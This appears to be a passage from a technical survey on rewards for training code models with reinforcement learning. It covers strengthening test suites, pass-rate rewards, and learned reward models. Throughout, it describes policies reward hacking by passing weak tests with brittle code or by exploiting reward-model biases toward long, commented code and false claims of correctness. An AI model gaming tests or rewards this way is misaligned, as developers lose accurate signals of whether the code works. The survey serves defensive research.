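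The most direct method is to write new inputs to expose wrong programs that pass the existing tests. *EvolveCoder* (2026) repeatedly refines its tests based on how candidate solutions behave on them. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a separate model to write tests and rewards that model when the policy's code fails them, so the tests get harder as the policy improves. It uses two models because a single model that wrote both code and tests could learn to write easy tests. However, the test writer can also earn reward by writing incorrect tests, since every correct program fails a test whose expected output is wrong.

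Targeted inputs are useful because even a large number of tests can miss an error. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), another pipeline for contest problems, includes examples of wrong programs that pass both TACO's tests and some of the tests HARDTESTGEN generated. Repeating the cycle of attack and repair can make tests much harder to exploit. Rajan cites work by Chong Zeng and colleagues in which this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

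Like EvalPlus, *Themis* produces a smaller suite for everyday use. It keeps tests that expose different wrong programs, along with the longest and shortest inputs. This cut the suites to about a fifth of their size, around 20 tests per problem, and lowered the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

### Finding the correct outputs

When the expected output comes from a reference solution, as in EvalPlus, the test may require details of the reference's behaviour that the task leaves open. *CodeMidas* compares each assertion with the task statement. If the statement fixes the output, the test requires the reference's exact value. If the statement only requires a certain type of error, the test checks only the type, not the message. An agent then looks for any remaining assertions about wording, ordering or internal structure that the statement does not support, and replaces them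 with checks on behaviour.

Many training problems have no trusted solution. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each of 124,006 programming questions and write about 20 tests for it, including the expected outputs. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote one solution per question. The researchers deleted every test that the solution failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. This removed about 30% of the questions, and the remaining ones had an average of 16 tests each.

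The method checks whether two models agree, and they may agree on a wrong answer. It can also delete the most valuable tests. If the stronger model overlooks an edge case that GPT-4o-mini got right, the filter removes the only test of that edge case. For small inputs, a slow program that tries every possibility is a safer source of answers, because it is simple enough to write correctly.

*ACE* (2026) uses no correct outputs for its generated tests and discards any test that makes every candidate program fail, treating the input as probably invalid. On a hard task, this rule would also discard a valid test that no candidate can pass yet. A reference solution makes it possible to distinguish an invalid test from a difficult one.

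### Running each test on a correct and a wrong program

Model-written tests often fail these checks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject wrong patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on it. Rajan examined six of these failures and found an ordinary bug in each test. One test expected a Django function to decode HTML characters, though the function encodes them, and another supplied the same keyword argument twice. If these tests had been used to compute the reward, the correct fix would have received no reward.

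Checking the reference solution catches those errors but not useless tests. Rajan also asked a judge model whether each test would block its target, then ran the tests to find out. Execution could settle 61 of the cases in which the judge said yes:

| What happened when the test ran | Tests |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passed and the wrong patch failed | 31 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
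| Both the reference solution and the wrong patch passed | 16 |

The judge was therefore right about half the time. The 16 tests in the last row would pass a check against the reference solution alone, but they don't strengthen the reward.

The errors add up over a whole repair. In the run without a reference check, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1. The standard was strict, since the new tests had to block every known wrong patch for the task. Eight tasks are also too few to estimate a general rate, and newer models may write better tests. But the problem also appears in SWEPatchTest, a benchmark Rajan cites, where only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

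The tooling that runs the checks can also fail without producing an error message. One of Rajan's scripts applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. In another run, a results file had changed, so almost all of the tests were written against the wrong patches. Rajan now recommends counting a test that crashes or does not run as a failed check, and stopping if a patch does not apply in full.

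Rajan's later pipeline keeps a test only after running it on both programs. It produced verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions. This 90% success rate is compatible with the earlier 61.9% failure rate because the pipeline needs only one good test for each wrong fix.

Some tests also give different results from one run to the next. *CodeMidas* runs each suite in six fresh containers. The suite must fail in the two where the feature is missing and pass in the four that have the reference solution.

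### Repairing the median tests

The three original tests for the median task accept the upper-middle program, the lookup table and the program that returns zero for an empty list. They also accept a fourth brittle program, which removes duplicates before finding the middle:

```python
# Drops duplicates
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(set(xs))
    m = len(s) // 2
    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 == 1 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
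```

The repair starts with the even-length rule, then covers the empty list and repeated values. The last row of the table shows a test that is too strict.

| New test | Correct | Upper middle | Lookup table | Zero on empty | Drops duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5 | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass | pass |
| [] raises any error | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
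| [1, 1, 5] gives 1 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| [] raises an error with the message "empty list" | pass | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |

Each of the first three tests rejects a brittle program that the other two accept, so all three are needed. The program that drops duplicates reduces [1, 1, 5] to 1 and 5 and returns 3. It passes the other two tests, and a developer who tested only the rules in the task description would miss it.

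The last test requires a particular error message, but the description doesn't specify one. The test would therefore reject `statistics.median` from Python's standard library, which is correct but raises an error with the message "no median for empty data". It also rejects the upper-middle and duplicate-dropping programs for the wrong reason, since both do raise an error on an empty list, but with different wording. The two-program check misses these faults. By that check, the test looks like the best of the four, because the reference solution passes it and every brittle program fails.

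So a test suite should also be run on correct programs that differ from the reference. *CodeMidas* has an agent attempt each task four times, and a reviewing agent then compares the test results with the task statement. If a correct attempt fails or a wrong one passes, the task is dropped. Rajan's results on the DeepSWE benchmark show why this step is worthwhile. New tests written for 12 confirmed wrong patches rejected 31 of 437 passing patches on the same tasks, including those 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which may be wrong in the same way or may be correct solutions that the new tests wrongly reject.

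### Tasks whose tests do not match the instructions

Adding inputs doesn't help if the tests check something other than what the task asks for, as in the PlasmaPy task whose tests never touch the broken import. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team removes such tasks. An agent explores the repository, reads the tests and runs commands to judge whether the instructions contain enough information to solve the task and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for.

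The team compared the agent's answers with human labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. The best setup took a majority vote of three runs and gave the agent some worked examples and the reference patch. It scored 90.8 on judging whether the instructions were clear and 81.2 on judging whether the tests matched them. Judging the tests is harder because the agent has to work out from source code what they check. Without the examples and the reference patch, the score for judging the tests was 75.0. At this accuracy, the filter will keep some mismatched tasks and discard some good ones. Discarding a good task matters little if there are many more, so such a filter suits large automatically built collections better than small hand-made ones.

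The team then trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows these gains as training curves but doesn't state their size. The filter removed unclear tasks as well as mismatched tests, so the gains can't be credited to better tests alone.

### What stronger tests add in training

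*Themis* provides the cleanest numerical comparison. It trained four Qwen models with GRPO on TACO problems, using either the original tests or the generated ones. The table gives the average score across LiveCodeBench and the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Before training | Original tests | Generated tests | Added by generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 1.2 |
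| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 | 1.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 where the table has 53.9, but its own three scores for that model average 53.9.)

For the two base models, training with the original tests produced more than 90% of the improvement. The instruction-tuned models gained less from training, and stronger tests accounted for a larger share of that gain. All four differences favor the stronger tests, which is encouraging, but the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. Its pipeline also dropped problems for which it could not generate tests, so the two training sets may have differed in more than their tests.

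A second experiment examined training with tests so weak that almost all code passes. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random tasks from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, lowered its average score from 57.2 to 56.7. Rewards quickly rose to nearly 1, after which most groups had no differences in reward for GRPO to use. Removing tasks that were too easy or had too few tests brought the average to 57.7, and adding generated tests to the filtered data raised it to 58.8.

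*ACECODER* reports much larger gains. After only 80 training steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base rose from 53.0% to 78.0% on the extended HumanEval, and from 44.4 to 52.3 on average across all benchmarks. The same training raised the instruction-tuned version's average by just 0.7 points. Zeng and colleagues compared the trained models with the untrained ones, so these figures measure the value of reinforcement learning with synthetic tests, but not how much worse the models would have been with weaker tests.

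They directly compared filtered and unfiltered tests only once, for choosing among finished programs. They trained a separate reward model on the results from each set of tests, then used each model to pick the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average score by 2.5 points for programs from Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.0 point for programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but it lowered both HumanEval scores for the Qwen programs.

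For agents that work on whole repositories, *CodeMidas* compared training on its 5,545 checked tasks with training on about 8,000 unchecked ones. The MiMo-V2.5 model scored higher after training on the checked tasks, by 4.59 points on DeepSWE, 4.49 on the project's own validation tasks and 0.59 on SWE-bench Pro. Its DeepSWE score rose from 10.0% to about 17.1% with the unchecked tasks and to 21.7% with the checked ones.

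The checks removed leaked solutions, unstable environments and tasks of unsuitable difficulty as well as bad tests, so stronger tests explain only part of the difference. The validation tasks had passed the same filters as the checked training set, which favours that set. Random variation may also be considerable. If each step used 32 tasks, as the listed batch size suggests, a 70-step run used at most 2,240 tasks, fewer than the full set or a random subset of 3,000 contains. Yet the model trained on the full set scored 2.65 points higher on DeepSWE than the one trained on the subset, so differences of that size could arise by chance.

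*Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared original and strengthened tests more directly, on repository tasks from R2E-Gym and two other collections. Stronger tests improved performance on held-out tasks and lowered the apparent success rate on the training tasks, as one would expect if some of the earlier successes were false positives. The paper's best-known result, 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified from a 4-billion-parameter model, came from raw R2E-Gym data before any strengthening, so it doesn't show whether better tests help. *EvolveCoder* also reports steadier training and consistent gains across coding benchmarks with its repeatedly refined tests.

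### Why these gains are larger than Zhang's

Zhang found that stronger tests added 0.20 points, with an upper limit of about 0.75. The gains in the *Themis* experiments were 0.8 to 1.8 points, only a little above that limit, so the difference between the two results is modest once comparisons with untrained models are excluded. Zhang's five runs per arm also give a much better estimate of the noise.

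The amount of training probably explains some of the remaining difference. The *Themis* runs lasted about 1,000 steps of 256 rollouts each, roughly 40 times as many rollouts as one of Zhang's runs. They also used models with 7 billion parameters, compared with 1 to 1.5 billion in Zhang's. Weak tests do the most harm when nearly every rollout passes. The KodCode run soon reached that stage, while Zhang's runs stayed well short of it.

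The kind of test also matters. Contest problems have time limits, and the *Themis* generators produce large inputs on which slow programs time out. LiveCodeBench also uses contest problems, so a model that learns to write fast code will score higher there. MBPP's short functions leave little room for this gain. The faulty tests in Zhang's stronger suite may also have offset some of its benefit.

No one has tested these explanations separately. For short programs, better tests will probably improve the trained model's score by one or two points, or by more if the original tests are so weak that rewards reach their maximum early. The larger gains reported for repository tasks come from comparisons that changed several things at once. Even when the trained model barely improves, stronger tests make the training score more accurate, and developers need an accurate score to choose between training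 methods.

### All-or-nothing and pass-rate rewards

Once the tests are sound, the developer has to turn their results into a reward. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed, which gives the policy something to learn from even when no rollout is fully correct.

A pass-rate reward can undo part of a repair. Suppose the median suite now has six tests, the three originals and the first three in the repair table, and a GRPO group contains eight rollouts:

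| Program | Rollouts | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 of 6 | +1.73 | +1.04 |
| Upper middle | 3 | 5 of 6 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Crashes on every input | 3 | 1 of 6 | −0.58 | −1.27 |

The upper-middle program fails the new even-length test, but a pass-rate reward still gives it a positive advantage because it scores above the group's average. Even the program that always crashes gets a sixth of the reward, since the empty-list test expects an error. If the crashing programs disappear, the upper-middle program falls below the average and starts to lose probability. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so with only two different scores left in the group, both rewards give the same advantages. In this example, the pass rate would delay the drop in the upper-middle program's probability but not prevent it.

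Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards. They trained three models on 3,521 contest-style problems for 768 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on 403 new problems. They also trained one model with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often one attempt passed every test and how often at least one of 16 attempts did.

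| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

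With one attempt, the all-or-nothing and pass-rate rewards gave nearly equal results except on Qwen3-4B, where all-or-nothing did better. With 16 attempts, all-or-nothing was ahead by about two points every time. The pass-rate reward sped up early learning in the first setup, but the advantage faded. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did starting with the pass-rate reward and switching to all-or-nothing after 256 steps.

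The pass rate did give a denser reward. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different values. To test whether this extra information helped, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which no rollout was fully correct, applied one update based on pass rates, and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood hardly changed, because different rollouts pushed the model in opposite directions.

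One example from Li and colleagues asks for the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12345. A program that multiplies everything together and then divides passes 84% of the tests before the numbers become so large that it runs out of time. Another program has the right general approach but contains a bug and passes fewer tests, so it gets a lower pass-rate reward even though it is much closer to a correct solution. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the failed programs and found this conflict in 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), where at least one program with an unsuitable approach became more likely while a nearly correct one became less likely. Those labels come from a model, but they are consistent with the measured updates.

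An all-or-nothing reward is therefore the better default for tasks that the policy can sometimes solve. For tasks it never solves, switching to easier ones may work better than giving partial credit. The drawback of all-or-nothing is that a single faulty test can deny a correct program any reward, whereas a pass-rate reward would be only slightly lower. If each test in a suite of 20 independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of suites contain at least one bad test. This makes it more important to run every new test on the reference solution and other correct programs before training begins.

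## Training and checking a learned reward model for code

Better tests don't help with code that can't run on its own. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* (a different project from the test generator of the same name) that most real code relies on outside dependencies. A learned reward model can score such code because it reads the code instead of running it.

### When a learned reward model is worth having

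The clearest use for a learned reward model is on problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 new contest-style problems and did not collect tests for them. They added these to about 24,000 tested problems and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the combined set, using the score from their learned reward model, CodeScaler, as the only reward. Qwen's average score on four benchmarks rose from 25.0 to 39.6. Training on the tested problems alone with the same reward raised it to 38.6, so the untested problems added about one point.

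A learned model's graded scores also let GRPO learn from groups in which every rollout passes or every one fails. This can help training, but it can also amplify meaningless score differences. If four correct programs score 0.99 and four equally correct ones score 0.97, GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1.

The remaining reason to use a learned reward model is to reward qualities that tests usually miss, such as readability or security. The case for a learned model is weaker where good tests exist and take little compute to run, because the model usually has to learn from test results anyway.

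### From rollouts to preference pairs

The usual training data are pairs of programs for the same task, one better than the other. If q is the task, c⁺ the better program, c⁻ the worse one and r the model's score, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here σ converts the score difference into the predicted probability that c⁺ is better. With equal scores, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better program scores two points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, so pairs in the wrong order influence training most.

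Only the differences between scores for the same task matter. Adding 10 to all of them changes neither the loss nor the GRPO advantages, since GRPO subtracts the group's average. A score of 4 therefore has no fixed meaning and cannot be read as a probability of being correct.

Zhu and colleagues built CodeScaler's training set as follows:

1. Train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of contest problems whose official solutions pass all their tests, with eight rollouts per problem.
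2. Discard the rollouts from the first 100 steps.
3. Label a program positive if it passes every test and negative if it fails any.
4. Pair positives with negatives from the same problem, which gave 52,574 pairs.
5. Add pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem, at a rate of about 30%.
6. Fine-tune Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, on the result.

The fifth step stops the policy from earning reward with good code that solves the wrong problem. On a test set that included such code, this step raised the probability that the reward model scores a correct program above an incorrect one from 91.1% to 99.0%.

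A learned model can also give a high score to code that doesn't parse. Before scoring, Zhu and colleagues extract a single code block and check its syntax. Code that fails gets a reward of 0, and any other code gets ln(1 + eᶻ), where z is the raw score. This formula always gives a positive number (−5 becomes 0.007 and 4 becomes 4.02), so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code. Adding the syntax check and the formula to the original Skywork model raised the trained policy's average from 29.3 to 32.0.

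### Weak tests produce weak labels

Suppose a developer labels programs for the median task with the three original tests. The correct program and the brittle ones all pass, so they appear only in pairs with failing programs. The loss trains the model to score the lookup table above code that crashes, but no pair for this task trains it to score the correct program above the lookup table. Pairs from other tasks may still teach the model to prefer general code.

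Tests that are too strict can make the worse program in a pair the preferred one. If the test for the exact message "empty list" were added, Python's `statistics.median` would fail, but a program that uses this message and returns the upper of two middle values would pass. Training on this pair would raise the brittle program's score relative to the correct one's.

Loose labelling can also undo the benefit of repairing a test suite. *ACECODER* counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests. The upper-middle program passes five of the six tests in the repaired median suite, or 83%, so this rule would make it a positive example. Zhu and colleagues compared their strict rule with a 70% threshold. Policies trained with the resulting reward models averaged 38.6 under the strict rule and 37.9 under the looser one. The strict version's lead comes entirely from MBPP, where it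 scored 4.8 points higher. The looser version did better on CodeContests and Codeforces, two sets of contest problems, by 1.1 and 1.8 points. The figures have no error bars, so they don't settle whether strict labels are better.

The source of the labels made a clearer difference. Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on rollouts from KodCode, a synthetic dataset whose tests GPT-4o wrote and checked against its own solutions. They then used both reward models to train policies on rStar-Coder, another synthetic dataset.

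| Reward during training on rStar-Coder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own tests | 23.3 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
| Reward model with KodCode labels | 23.8 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Reward model with DeepCoder labels | 24.5 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The model trained on KodCode labels did worse than plain test results on two of the three benchmarks, while the one trained on DeepCoder labels did better on all three. The datasets also contain different problems, so differences in their tests may not explain the whole gap.

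One rStar-Coder task shows how synthetic tests can lose their hardest cases. The task is to count the ways to plant a flowerbed of 2n − 2 spaces so that it contains a run of exactly n flowers of one type, for n up to 30. The tests stop at n = 9, probably because the model-generated answers used as expected outputs no longer matched each other on larger inputs. A program that tries every arrangement passes these tests, but its running time roughly doubles with each extra space, so n = 30 would take about four trillion times as long as n = 9. If these tests supplied the training labels, that program would be labeled a positive example.

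### How the main systems differ

CodeScaler scores short, self-contained programs, while *SWE-RM* describes a model for agents that fix bugs in repositories. Its researchers collected more than 400,000 agent runs, kept about 100,000 usable ones and labelled them with the fail-to-pass tests. They dropped tasks that no run had solved, because these tasks often had faulty tests or descriptions. The model reads one run and its final patch, then predicts "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Because it lies between 0 and 1, a developer can compare it with the actual success rate. Because the runs were long, the model could score only 12.5% of them with room for 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% with room for 128,000.

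Paul and colleagues wanted a model that could judge several qualities in several programming languages. The prompt can name the quality to judge. They took many of their training pairs from GitHub, pairing a file's versions before and after a change. They kept a change only if several language models agreed that it had a single purpose, such as fixing a bug or closing a security hole. The training objective adds two terms to the pairwise loss. One trains the network to predict the text of the better program, and the other keeps scores from drifting far from zero.

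On its developers' benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM chose the correct program in 91.8% of correctness pairs and the faster one in 83.7% of speed pairs. CodeScaler scored 87.4% and 61.3%, and guessing would score 50%. Many of the benchmark's pairs come from the same kind of GitHub data as Themis-RM's training set, which favours Themis-RM. Even so, a version of Themis-RM trained only on correctness scored 58.8% on speed, so training on correctness does little to help a model recognise efficient code.

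*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies models that reason in text before giving a verdict. Each model is given two to five programs, exactly one of which is correct, and GRPO rewards it for picking that one. The researchers removed parts of the training method one at a time. Sampling fresh answers from the model during training mattered most at 1.5 billion parameters, where average accuracy fell from 44.4% to 21.1% without it. Long reasoning mattered most at 14 billion parameters, where raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increased average accuracy from 62.7% to 80.5% but required more than four times as much compute per training step. A developer who used such a model as a reward would have to run its reasoning on every group of rollouts and convert its choices into rewards.

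| System | Training data | Parameters | Training objective | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler | 52,574 pairs from contest problems | 1.7 to 8 billion | Pairwise loss | Trained policies 1.55 points (8B) and 4.23 points (14B) above those trained on test results |
| SWE-RM | About 100,000 agent runs | 30 billion, 3 billion active | Predict yes or no | 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified when combined with tests, 51.8% with tests alone |
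| Themis-RM | More than 350,000 pairs, five qualities, eight languages | 0.6 to 32 billion | Pairwise loss with two added terms | Largest model right on 91.8% of all benchmark pairs |
| Aletheia | 50,000 lists of programs | 1.5 to 14 billion | Reason, then name the correct program | Largest model right on 88.0% of new lists |

CodeScaler's advantage over test results is surprising because its labels came from the same DeepCoder tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to its graded scores. CodeScaler may also apply what it learned on one problem to others with weaker tests, and it may benefit from starting with a network that could already recognize good answers to some extent. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

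Aletheia's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 66.8% on lists where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, while guessing would give about 32%. The wrong programs in its training lists had passed at most half of the tests. A training method that used less compute and learned from a fixed set of answers did little better, at 67.6%. A lack of difficult training examples may explain the drop, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues advise including every kind of comparison the model is likely to meet. Brittle code passes all the reward tests, so it may be even harder to judge.

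### Why picking the best sample is a poor check

Developers often test a reward model by having it score several programs and checking whether the highest-scoring one is correct. This measures how well the model can select a final answer, but GRPO uses every score in the group, not only the highest.

Take the earlier group of two robust, three brittle and three failing programs, and suppose two reward models score them as follows.

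| Program | Rollouts | Model 1 score | Model 1 advantage | Model 2 score | Model 2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2 | 0.92 | +0.81 | 0.92 | +1.67 |
| Brittle | 3 | 0.90 | +0.75 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Failing | 3 | 0.10 | −1.29 | 0.10 | −0.87 |

Both models select a robust program, so this check gives them the same result. In training, model 1 is hardly better than the weak tests, which gave robust and brittle code +0.77 each. More than half of model 1's positive reinforcement goes to brittle code, while training with model 2 makes brittle code less likely.

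If the failing programs disappear, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would in principle make model 1's gap of 0.02 count as much as a large one. But real scores are noisy, and the division magnifies the noise too. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, model 1 scores a brittle program above a robust one 39% of the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. When scores vary too little across a policy's outputs, true quality rises slowly, even if the reward model ranks those outputs accurately. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. Model 1 would help train a policy to avoid failing code, but would do little to improve it after that.

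The check also misses scoring errors among programs ranked below the top one. Suppose a group has four correct programs, scored 0.95, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and four wrong ones, all scored 0.6. The highest-scored program is correct, but GRPO lowers the probability of the other three correct programs and raises the probability of all four wrong ones.

Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. For each reward model, the table shows how well it chose among eight programs and how well a policy trained on its scores performed, both averaged over four benchmarks.

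| Reward model | Choosing the best of 8 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.2 | 38.6 |

The largest CodeScaler was best at both choosing and training. Among the other four models, Skywork was the best at choosing but the worst at training. CodeScaler's syntax check explains part of this, but even with that check and the reward formula, Skywork scored 32.0, below the smallest CodeScaler.

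### Accuracy and calibration

*SWE-RM* describes two early versions of its reward model that improved the choice of final patch by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with one as the reward produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

Two other measures did distinguish them. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it differed by 0.095. Calibration is how closely scores match success rates. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted runs into ten bins by score and compared each bin's average score with the share of its runs that were correct:

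$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\big|$$

Here nₘ is the number of runs in bin m and n is the total number of runs. If 100 runs score 0.9 and 60 of them are correct, their bin has an error of 0.3. The better version's calibration error was a third of the other's.

In the worked example, AUC is 1 for both models because each scores the robust programs highest. Calibration error is higher for model 1 (about 0.36, against 0.17 for model 2) because model 1 gives a score of 0.90 to brittle programs that are never correct. Calibration can therefore reveal a failure that does not show up in the other two measures.

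Whether poor calibration caused the collapse is less clear. The two early versions were trained on the same amount of data, but the data differed in its sources, the models that produced the runs and the ratio of successes to failures. In a later experiment, the reward model described as poorly calibrated had only 5,000 training examples, compared with about 100,000 for the final SWE-RM, so it was probably worse in many ways. The paper's theoretical argument also treats the raw score as the reward, but GRPO rescales scores within each group, so halving every score would ruin calibration without changing any advantage. Calibration matters more when a developer adds the score to a test result or accepts code that scores above a fixed threshold.

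AUC and calibration can also be misleading if the developer pools all tasks, as *SWE-RM* does for AUC. Suppose a policy solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A reward model that recognises only which half a task belongs to, and scores every rollout 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, has perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.90. But all rollouts on the same task get the same score, so they give GRPO no training signal. Using the model to choose among several samples for the same task would reveal this flaw, because its choices would be no better than chance. For GRPO, it is therefore better to calculate AUC within each task, using the current policy's rollouts and labels from stronger tests than the reward uses. A separate figure for wrong programs that pass the reward tests would show how well the model recognises brittle code.

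In *SWE-RM*'s experiments, more training data made the reward model better at choosing patches and at separating correct runs from wrong ones. It also reduced the calibration error, which was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Patch selection had almost stopped improving by 25,000 examples, while the separation between correct and wrong runs continued to grow. A developer who measured only patch selection might have stopped collecting data too early.

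### Long code, comments and confident claims

Zhu and colleagues examined CodeScaler's mistakes on DeepCoder problems and found that the answer it scored highest in a group was wrong about 20% of the time. These wrong answers were 28% longer than correct highest-scored answers, contained 37% more algorithmic keywords and came with 38% more reasoning text. Correct answers that received the lowest score in their group were about half as long as wrong answers with low scores.

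In one of these problems, a string represents white balls as 0s and black balls as 1s, and the task is to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97. A wrong one of 661 characters, with a comment on almost every step, scored 7.53. It counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left, so it returns 1 instead of 0 for the string "01", where the black ball is already on the right. The code is tidy and its logic is almost right, so a model that does not run it can easily miss the error.

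Agent runs contain even more text that can mislead a reward model. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that models trained to judge these runs relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, even though only the patch determines whether the bug is fixed. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the model attended most to the agent's thoughts and judged a wrong fix correct. According to *SWE-RM*'s comparison of such systems, this model received the patch as well as the run, so including the patch is not enough to prevent such errors.

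Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured the effect of comments and claims. They asked untrained reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to choose between a correct program and a wrong one, altered one of the programs without affecting whether it was correct, and asked again. When a false claim of correctness in the wrong program changed the answer, the new answer was wrong 72% of the time, compared with 71% for misleading comments in the correct program. Compressing the code or renaming its variables gave roughly 50%, about what random switching would produce. These percentages cover only the answers that changed, so they don't show how often that happened.

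Training reduces the problem, especially in larger models. The 14-billion-parameter Aletheia model was right 88.0% of the time on unaltered lists and 83.7% on lists that contained the six most misleading alterations. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 65.0%. Paul and colleagues applied the same alterations to pairs of Python programs. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly 57.7% of the time, CodeScaler 75.4% and the largest Themis-RM 83.0%.

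Training will push a policy toward exploiting these weaknesses. When Zhu and colleagues used the Skywork model as the reward on their 44,000 problems, answers grew extremely long, scores fell and training collapsed. With AceCodeRM, the policy got steadily worse. Training with CodeScaler remained stable, and in a separate run of 650 steps, both the CodeScaler score and the share of programs passing the tests continued to rise. This is good evidence that the policy did not learn to raise its score while failing more tests. It is weaker evidence about whether the code was brittle, because brittle code also passes the tests.

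Before training the policy, developers can run a similar test by removing the comments and the agent's commentary from a sample of programs, or adding a claim of correctness, and measuring how much the scores change. If these harmless edits change scores as much as real bugs do, the policy can earn reward by changing its comments and claims without improving the code. Training the reward model on pairs in which the better program is short and plain and the worse one is long and well commented would address this bias.

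### Learned scores compared and combined with tests

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that tests can give sparse or brittle signals, while scoring code without running it can be less reliable and is sometimes influenced by style. A learned model may detect a missing check for an empty list even if no test covers it, and a test can catch an error in code that looks reasonable.

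*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing among many candidate programs by how many model-written tests each one passed worked better than choosing by a reward model's grades. On the extended HumanEval, a single attempt by Llama3-8B succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for programs chosen by the reward model and 72.0% for those chosen by the tests. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, with 83.5% for the reward model and 86.4% for the tests. On the extended MBPP, the reward model lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 70.5% to 66.7%, while the tests raised it to 76.0%. Newer reward models are more competitive with tests. One of them, CodeScaler, chose about as well as a method that writes and runs eight tests per problem.

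Combining the two methods seems to work better than using either alone. *SWE-RM* adds its learned score s, between 0 and 1, to a reward from the tests:

$$R = s + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent does not finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

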